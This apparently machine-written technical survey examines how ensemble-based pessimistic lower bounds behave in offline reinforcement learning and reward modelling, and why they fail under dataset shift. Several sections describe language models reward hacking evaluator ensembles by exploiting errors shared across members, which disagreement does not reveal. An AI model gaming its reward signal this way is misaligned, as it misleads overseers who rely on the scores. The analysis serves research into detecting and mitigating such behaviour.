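An and colleagues train every critic towards the same target, the recorded reward plus the discounted lowest estimate of the next state's value. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) show in *Why So Pessimistic?* that sharing a pessimistic target can produce an optimistic score. They compare this method with independent targets, where each critic learns from its own estimate of the next state's value and the analyst subtracts the standard deviation only at the end.

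For very wide networks, the value of an action is a weighted sum of quantities estimated at other states, and some weights can be negative when the network extrapolates. Suppose the value depends on two such quantities with weights 1 and −0.5, and the members' independent errors in them have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. With shared targets, the weights multiply the penalties, so the score changes by −(1 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1) = +0.4, which is a bonus for uncertainty. With independent targets, the weights multiply each member's errors before the spread is computed, which gives a penalty of √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51. Independent targets never produce a bonus, because a standard deviation cannot be negative.

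Ghasemipour and colleagues checked this with linear models on 1,000 randomly generated problems. They discarded the problems where the calculation might not converge. In 221 of the remaining problems, shared targets gave a bonus to at least one action.

The MSG algorithm uses independent targets. In the hardest tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze using records of other journeys. The table compares MSG with IQL, the previous best method.

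| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

With shared targets, ensembles of both sizes failed these tasks completely. On the walking and hopping robots, 64 independent critics did no better than four. A shared minimum matched MSG there with four critics, but with 64 it became much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. This fits poorly with An and colleagues' gains from larger ensembles, though the two studies used different implementations.

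These scores are little evidence of the accuracy of any quantile. MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations, and for a normal posterior even four corresponds to the 0.003 percent quantile. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the multiplier separately for each task, and in most of the maze tasks they also added a second penalty on actions outside the data. Ensembles that share parts of one network need less computation but were unreliable in the mazes, so the extra computation for separate networks was hard to avoid.

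### A weighted mixture instead of a fixed quantile

An ensemble can also consist of N learned models of the environment, with the policy scored by its k-th lowest value across them. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) objects that this score ignores every model except one. The score also limits the level of caution to steps of 1/N, and at k = 1 it is the worst case over the N models, which the paper considers too conservative.

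The PhyB method draws ten models from a larger trained pool. For each state and action, it keeps the five models that predict the lowest average next value q and averages their predictions with weights proportional to exp(−q/λ). If the five predictions are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 and λ is 0.33, the lowest gets 48 percent of the weight and the score is 1.19. A larger λ moves the score towards the plain average of 1.4. Unlike a quantile, this score depends on the unit of reward. If all five predictions were ten times larger, the score would be almost exactly the minimum unless the analyst also multiplied λ by ten.

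PhyB averaged 91.0 on the 18 robot datasets that An and colleagues used. PMDB, an earlier method that centres its weights on a single quantile, averaged 88.2. Lin and colleagues did not include EDAC in their comparison. When they replaced the mixture with a single model from the lowest five, scores fell on all 12 datasets they tested, and the average dropped from 103 to 92.

The evidence for combining several models is stronger than the evidence for discarding the optimistic ones. In a test on three datasets, the best setting tried used five models and kept all five. Keeping the lowest five of twelve reduced the scores by 7 to 10 points. All three datasets included expert behaviour, where less caution may be safe.

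Lin and colleagues describe PhyB's score as a lower bound on the policy's true value, on average over ensembles, provided that the true dynamics are almost certainly among the sampled models. They consider it possible to come close to meeting this condition with good data and a large pool. However, their inequality allows the score to exceed the true value by up to λγ·ln k/(1 − γ), which is zero only if k = 1. With k = 5, λ = 0.33 and the common discount factor γ = 0.99, this is about 53 units of total discounted reward. In one simulated robot task they plotted, the score stayed below the actual return throughout training, but the theorem does not guarantee this even when the true model is in the ensemble.

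## How ensemble bounds fail under dataset shift

An ensemble's spread measures how far its members are from one another, but a lower bound has to account for how far they are from the truth. If the members are ideal draws from the posterior, the two distances match on average. They can differ greatly under dataset shift, when deployment data differ from the training data. Networks with the same design and training data often err in the same direction when they extrapolate, so they can agree closely on a wrong answer.

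### Shared and individual errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into two parts. They study panels of models that score a language model's answers, but the algebra applies to any ensemble. Write the error of member j as

e_j = c + u_j,

where c is common to all members and u_j belongs to member j alone. If these parts are independent and there are J members, then

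variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average squared disagreement = (1 − 1/J)·Var(u).

Adding members to the ensemble averages out their individual errors but doesn't reduce the error they all share. This shared error also doesn't contribute to the disagreement between members.

Suppose five ensemble members predict 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 for an option whose true value is 0.4. Their mean is 0.90 and their standard deviation is 0.016, so the lower bound, the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, is 0.87. A second option is worth 0.7, and the members' predictions for it range from 0.60 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05, so its lower bound is 0.57. The pessimistic rule picks the first option because its lower bound is higher, with a regret of 0.3.

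With many members, the mean's error is the shared error c. If s is the standard deviation of the individual errors, the bound is correct whenever c is at most 1.645·s. If c is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation r·s, the bound is correct with probability Φ(1.645/r). At r = 3, coverage is 71 percent instead of the nominal 95 percent. The table also gives the correlation between two members' errors for each r. The last column assumes ten equally good options whose shared errors are independent.

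| Correlation between members' errors | Shared error relative to spread | Coverage of one bound | Coverage of the highest of ten bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 79% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 71% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 57% | 0.3% |

The first row describes ideal posterior draws, whose shared error is as large as their spread. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the two equal on unfamiliar inputs.

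Nobody can find the shared error from the predictions alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function h to the true values and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves all the predictions the same. The five predictions near 0.90 fit a true value of 0.9 with no shared error as well as they fit a true value of 0.4 with a shared error of 0.5. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or a further assumption. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the measured uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. A large shared error with a small spread violates this assumption.

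### Searching for the highest bound

A policy that maximises the bound makes matters worse, because it looks for inputs on which the shared error is favourable. Afrin and Shihab analyse a generator that produces K candidate answers and selects the one with the highest average score. If v limits the variance of the mean's error, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most

b + √(2v·ln K)

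on average, where b is any error that is the same for every answer to the question. That constant error does not affect which answer wins, although it does mislead someone who relies on the score as a forecast.

Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between members' errors is 0.9. With many members and 100 equally good answers, the highest average score is about 2.4 too high. The standard deviation across members is 0.32, so subtracting 1.645 times that amount reduces the overestimate by 0.52. With 10,000 answers, the overestimate grows to about 3.7, but the penalty is still 0.52.

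These figures apply to candidates drawn from a fixed distribution. Training is a more dangerous kind of search because each round produces more of whatever scored well before. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to adaptive search only if the errors, given all earlier results of the search, remain centred on zero and equally limited in size. An optimiser that has found a way to get inflated scores breaks this condition.

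### Distorted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on versions with 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. They also shifted a dataset of advertisement clicks by replacing some categories with random ones.

The main measure of calibration compares confidence with accuracy. If a classifier is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence, the gap is 0.20. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all confidence levels. The table shows the median and upper quartile of this error across the shifted datasets. The second method rescales a single network's confidence to fit unshifted held-out data.

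| Shifted data | Single network | Rescaled network | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 images, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet images, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet images, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advertisement clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

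Ensembles were clearly the best calibrated method on images, but on click data they were no better calibrated than a single network. Every method, including ensembles, became less well calibrated as the shift grew stronger. In a separate test with bacterial DNA, some of it from classes absent from training, even the best method was right less than 65 percent of the time when its confidence was at least 90 percent.

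These results support ensembles over single networks, but they provide little evidence about low quantiles because the calibration error is measured on the averaged prediction. It also counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, whereas a lower bound fails only when it is too high.

### When the nearly exact posterior does worse

Replacing an ensemble with a closer approximation of the posterior can make predictions under dataset shift worse. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose samples approach exact posterior draws as it runs longer. For CIFAR-10 they used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The average prediction over these samples was more accurate than that of a 50-member ensemble on clean images. On distorted images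 it was the worst of the five methods they compared, and at high distortion even a single ordinary network did better.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, report that the Bayesian average was 44 percent accurate on the most heavily pixelated images, compared with 69 percent for a network trained to find the single most probable setting of its weights. They explain that the problem arises from weights that the training data do not constrain. In a collection of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so their input value is zero and the weights on them never affect a training prediction. The posterior for those weights is therefore the same as the prior. If noise lights up the corners, each posterior sample multiplies that noise by random weights. Training for the single most probable setting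 penalises large weights and drives the unused ones to zero, so noise in the corners does not affect that network's predictions.

The random contributions average to zero in a linear model but often don't in a neural network, which usually replaces negative sums with zero in the next step. If a random contribution is equally likely to be 2 or −2, its average is 0 before this step and 1 after it. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data.

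A better approximation to this posterior would therefore not have made the predictions robust. But the experiments measured average predictions, and a prior that harms the average can help a lower bound. The random weights make posterior samples disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and a pessimistic rule depends on that disagreement. When the first paper tested whether low confidence can identify unfamiliar images, the nearly exact posterior was less confident about a photograph of a house number than about a familiar image 88 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for an ensemble. Neither paper tested whether low posterior quantiles covered the true values.

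### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores responses by how likely people are to prefer them. During training, the score keeps rising, but the quality of the responses can start to fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. Training causes the dataset shift, because the language model moves towards responses unlike those that people compared to train the reward model.

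*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported encouraging results for pessimism. The study trained ensembles of five small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. In some tests, 25 percent of the training labels were deliberately wrong. The ensembles were first used to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. Ranking by each response's lowest score from the ensemble, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, prevented overoptimisation in this test. Ranking by the mean alone did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small added penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably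 lowered performance.

The members in this experiment shared one pretrained network and differed mainly in the random initialization of their final layer and the order of their data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether more varied members would do better, using human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five networks from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were nearly equal in accuracy on familiar data but often disagreed on responses that scored highly, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

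The researchers picked the best of 64 candidate short summaries of online posts and compared it with the original model's output. A larger reward model scored the selected summary higher 85.3 percent of the time when a single model made the selection, 87.3 percent for ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and 90 percent for ensembles whose members did not. Selecting by the ensemble's lowest score generally worked less well than selecting by its mean, so these gains came more from averaging out individual errors than from pessimism.

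Even the varied ensembles had clear shared errors. After training for helpfulness, a language model gave roughly 50 percent of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so neither a low quantile nor a larger penalty on disagreement would have prevented them.

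The evaluator in such tests can also share the ensemble's errors. The larger reward model had learned from the same preferences as the ensemble members, and Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used a different language model as the judge. Coste and colleagues' results likewise depend on an artificial standard, which may be easier for small reward models to imitate than human judgement.

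*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training can amplify reward hacking when a reasoning model later learns online. The study took both the reward and the measure of uncertainty from three copies of one small language model, trained on resampled data. An error common to all three would therefore raise the reward without raising the uncertainty.

### Correct ranking with the wrong size

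An ensemble's spread can identify the predictions most likely to be wrong and still greatly understate the errors. Singh (2026, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*) found this in RWM-U, a method that trains a robot's policy inside a learned simulator. RWM-U subtracts the disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors from the reward. Singh compared its predictions with ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged robot.

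After 100 simulated steps, the rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error was 0.90. But only 4.6 percent of errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the ensemble, compared with 68 percent for a calibrated normal distribution. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the spread would be about 17 times too small, and the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations would fall below the true value only 54 percent of the time.

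Two features of the design reduce the spread. The five members share most of one network, so their predictions can differ only in how they use that network's output. The program also starts every member's next step from the ensemble's average prediction, so their differences do not accumulate. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33 percent. Even after a single step, errors were larger than the spread implied.

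The study covers one robot and one way of walking, and it is unclear from the available files which recordings the published model was trained on. The spread failed even without the robot entering a new environment, because a simulator drifts away from recorded states as its errors build up. Singh did not train a policy, so the study does not show how much the error in the spread harms decisions.

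A larger multiplier can correct all the bounds only if every spread is too small by the same factor. Suppose options A and B have estimates of 0.80 and 0.75 and the same spread of 0.02, but the true standard error is 0.34 for A and 0.04 for B. The pessimistic rule prefers A whatever the multiplier, because both options get the same penalty. Accurate 95 percent lower bounds would be 0.24 for A and 0.68 for B, which favor B.

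*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting how well models will perform on unfamiliar data, also found good ranking alongside poor calibration in image classification. On two shifted datasets, agreement between models had rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 with performance, although calibration was poor on both and worse on the dataset with the higher correlation. Disagreement can therefore help people decide which cases to check first, but a decision-maker who needs a lower bound on the value has to measure the errors as well.

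### Confidence bounds under shift

A lower confidence bound does not account for a change of population either. Suppose a trial samples 100 patients from a population with a true recovery rate of 0.9, so the 95 percent Hoeffding lower bound averages 0.78. If the rate is only 0.4 among the patients who later receive the treatment, the bound will almost certainly exceed it. A trial of 10,000 patients would raise the average bound to about 0.89, even further above 0.4.

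To extend the bound to the new population, the analyst needs an assumption about how the two populations are related. If at least 90 percent of the new cases come from the same distribution as the trial, and no outcome is worth less than 0, the new value is at least 0.9 times the old one. The bound then falls from 0.78 to 0.70. For the bound to hold in this example, the analyst would have had to allow for nearly half of the new cases to be different, a figure that cannot be estimated from the trial data.

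Dependence between observations reduces coverage in the same way as shared errors in an ensemble. Suppose the 100 patients come from five hospitals, 20 from each, and outcomes within a hospital have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as it would be for independent patients, so the trial is only as precise as one with about 21 independent patients. A normal 95 percent bound that ignores the hospitals has coverage of Φ(1.645/√4.8), or 77 percent. Afrin and Shihab use the same formula to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to; for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the number is 1.09.

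### Which failure is easier to notice

A confidence bound rests on a few stated assumptions that a reviewer can check. The records show that the patients came from five hospitals, so a reviewer can compare their ages and diagnoses with those of the new patients before treatment starts. An ensemble's spread has no such list of assumptions. A reviewer can still compare the inputs, but close agreement among the members makes the check seem unnecessary. The ensemble's small spread was its most misleading feature in the example with a true value of 0.4.

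An ordinary confidence bound does not change with new inputs, so the Hoeffding bound from the trial stays at 0.78 even for an unusual patient. An ensemble's predictions often become less certain on unusual inputs, as they did for most of the photographs of house numbers. An ensemble can therefore warn of an unusual input when an ordinary bound cannot, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that the input resembles the training data.

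Some shifts do not change the inputs. If bacteria become resistant to a drug, new patients may have the same ages and symptoms as earlier ones but fail to recover. Neither the confidence bound nor the ensemble will change until someone records new outcomes. Both methods are then equally easy to check against those outcomes.

### More varied members

Varied pretraining lowers the correlation between members' errors. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise the coverage of a single bound from 71 to 79 percent, as long as the members' errors did not grow. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that varied pretraining helps in practice, but five full pretraining runs take far more compute than five rounds of fine-tuning. The members of their ensembles still learned from the same human comparisons and shared any mistakes that came from them.

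More disagreement between ensemble members does not always improve the bound. Adding random noise to every member widens the spread and lowers the bound without reducing the error the members share. This may restore coverage on average, but it penalises accurate and inaccurate predictions alike. Using different data sources or different kinds of model is more promising because it can reduce the shared error.

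### Recalibration on new data

Recalibration adjusts the width of a bound to fit errors on labelled cases. Ovadia and colleagues tested a common version that fits one number on unshifted data. It helped less than an ensemble on distorted images and did worse than no correction on advertisement clicks. Singh rescaled the published model's spread separately for each number of simulated steps, fitting the scale on nine recordings and testing on the tenth. This restored coverage within one standard deviation but not within two, so large errors, on which a pessimistic bound depends, were still too common.

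*UNIQ* (2026) applies conformal calibration to offline reinforcement learning because the scale of an ensemble's spread varies from task to task. Conformal methods generally use errors on held-out cases to set the width of a margin. Their standard guarantee requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new policy that visits different states breaks this requirement.

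The labelled cases therefore have to come from where the errors are. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the example of an automated judge that scores a model's outputs. If the judge overrates outputs that the original model rarely produces, samples from that model will include too few of them to reveal the error. If the judge underrates typical outputs, training moves the model away from them, so samples from the trained model miss the error. The paper proposes sampling from the trained model with extra weight on outputs that this model rarely produces, which finds the error in both cases. Further training against the corrected judge could still move the model towards outputs that nobody has sampled.

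Afrin and Shihab show that when another model supplies the reference labels, random noise in those labels looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the members will seem to share an error of that size even if they share none. Using two reference judges solves this problem if their errors are independent, but two closely related language models are unlikely to meet that condition.

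A few real outcomes can expose a large error shared by the ensemble's members. Suppose the option that the ensemble scored near 0.90 either succeeds or fails, with a true success rate of 0.4. After 20 independent trials under the new conditions, a 95 percent upper Hoeffding bound has a 98 percent chance of falling below the ensemble's lowest prediction of 0.88. The same trials also provide a lower confidence bound that does not depend on the ensemble. However, trials may be impossible in an offline problem, and a policy that changes again will need new ones.

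### Priors that stay wide away from the data

A prior can keep a bound low for conditions missing from the training data, but an ensemble trained in the ordinary way may not. Suppose a machine's performance is 0.9 when its warning light is off and 0.4 when it is on, and the light was off in every training record. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights gives the light a weight of zero in every ensemble member, so all the members predict a value near 0.9 whether the light is on or off.

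If a Bayesian gives the light's effect a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the 5 percent quantile when the light is on is about 0.08, which is below 0.4. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the quantile is 0.74, which is above 0.4, so the bound fails. The data do not update this prior in either case, so the protection comes entirely from choosing a wide enough prior. The fixed random functions that Osband and colleagues add to each network serve the same purpose.

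To make the average prediction more robust, Izmailov and colleagues instead propose a prior that gives almost no variance to weights on inputs that were constant in training. This substantially improved accuracy on noisy images, although the Bayesian average still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. The narrow prior is sensible for a black corner pixel, which is unrelated to the digit someone wrote. For the warning light, it would bring back the false agreement near 0.9. Someone has to judge whether an unfamiliar input is likely to matter, because the training data don't distinguish the pixel from the light.

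Wide priors can also make a pessimistic rule useless. If 25 inputs that never varied in training all change at once, and each has an independent effect with a prior standard deviation of 0.5, their total effect has a standard deviation of 2.5. When values lie between 0 and 1, that is enough uncertainty for the rule to reject almost any new option. A wide prior on the effects of recorded inputs also doesn't account for a cause that nobody recorded, such as wear inside a machine.
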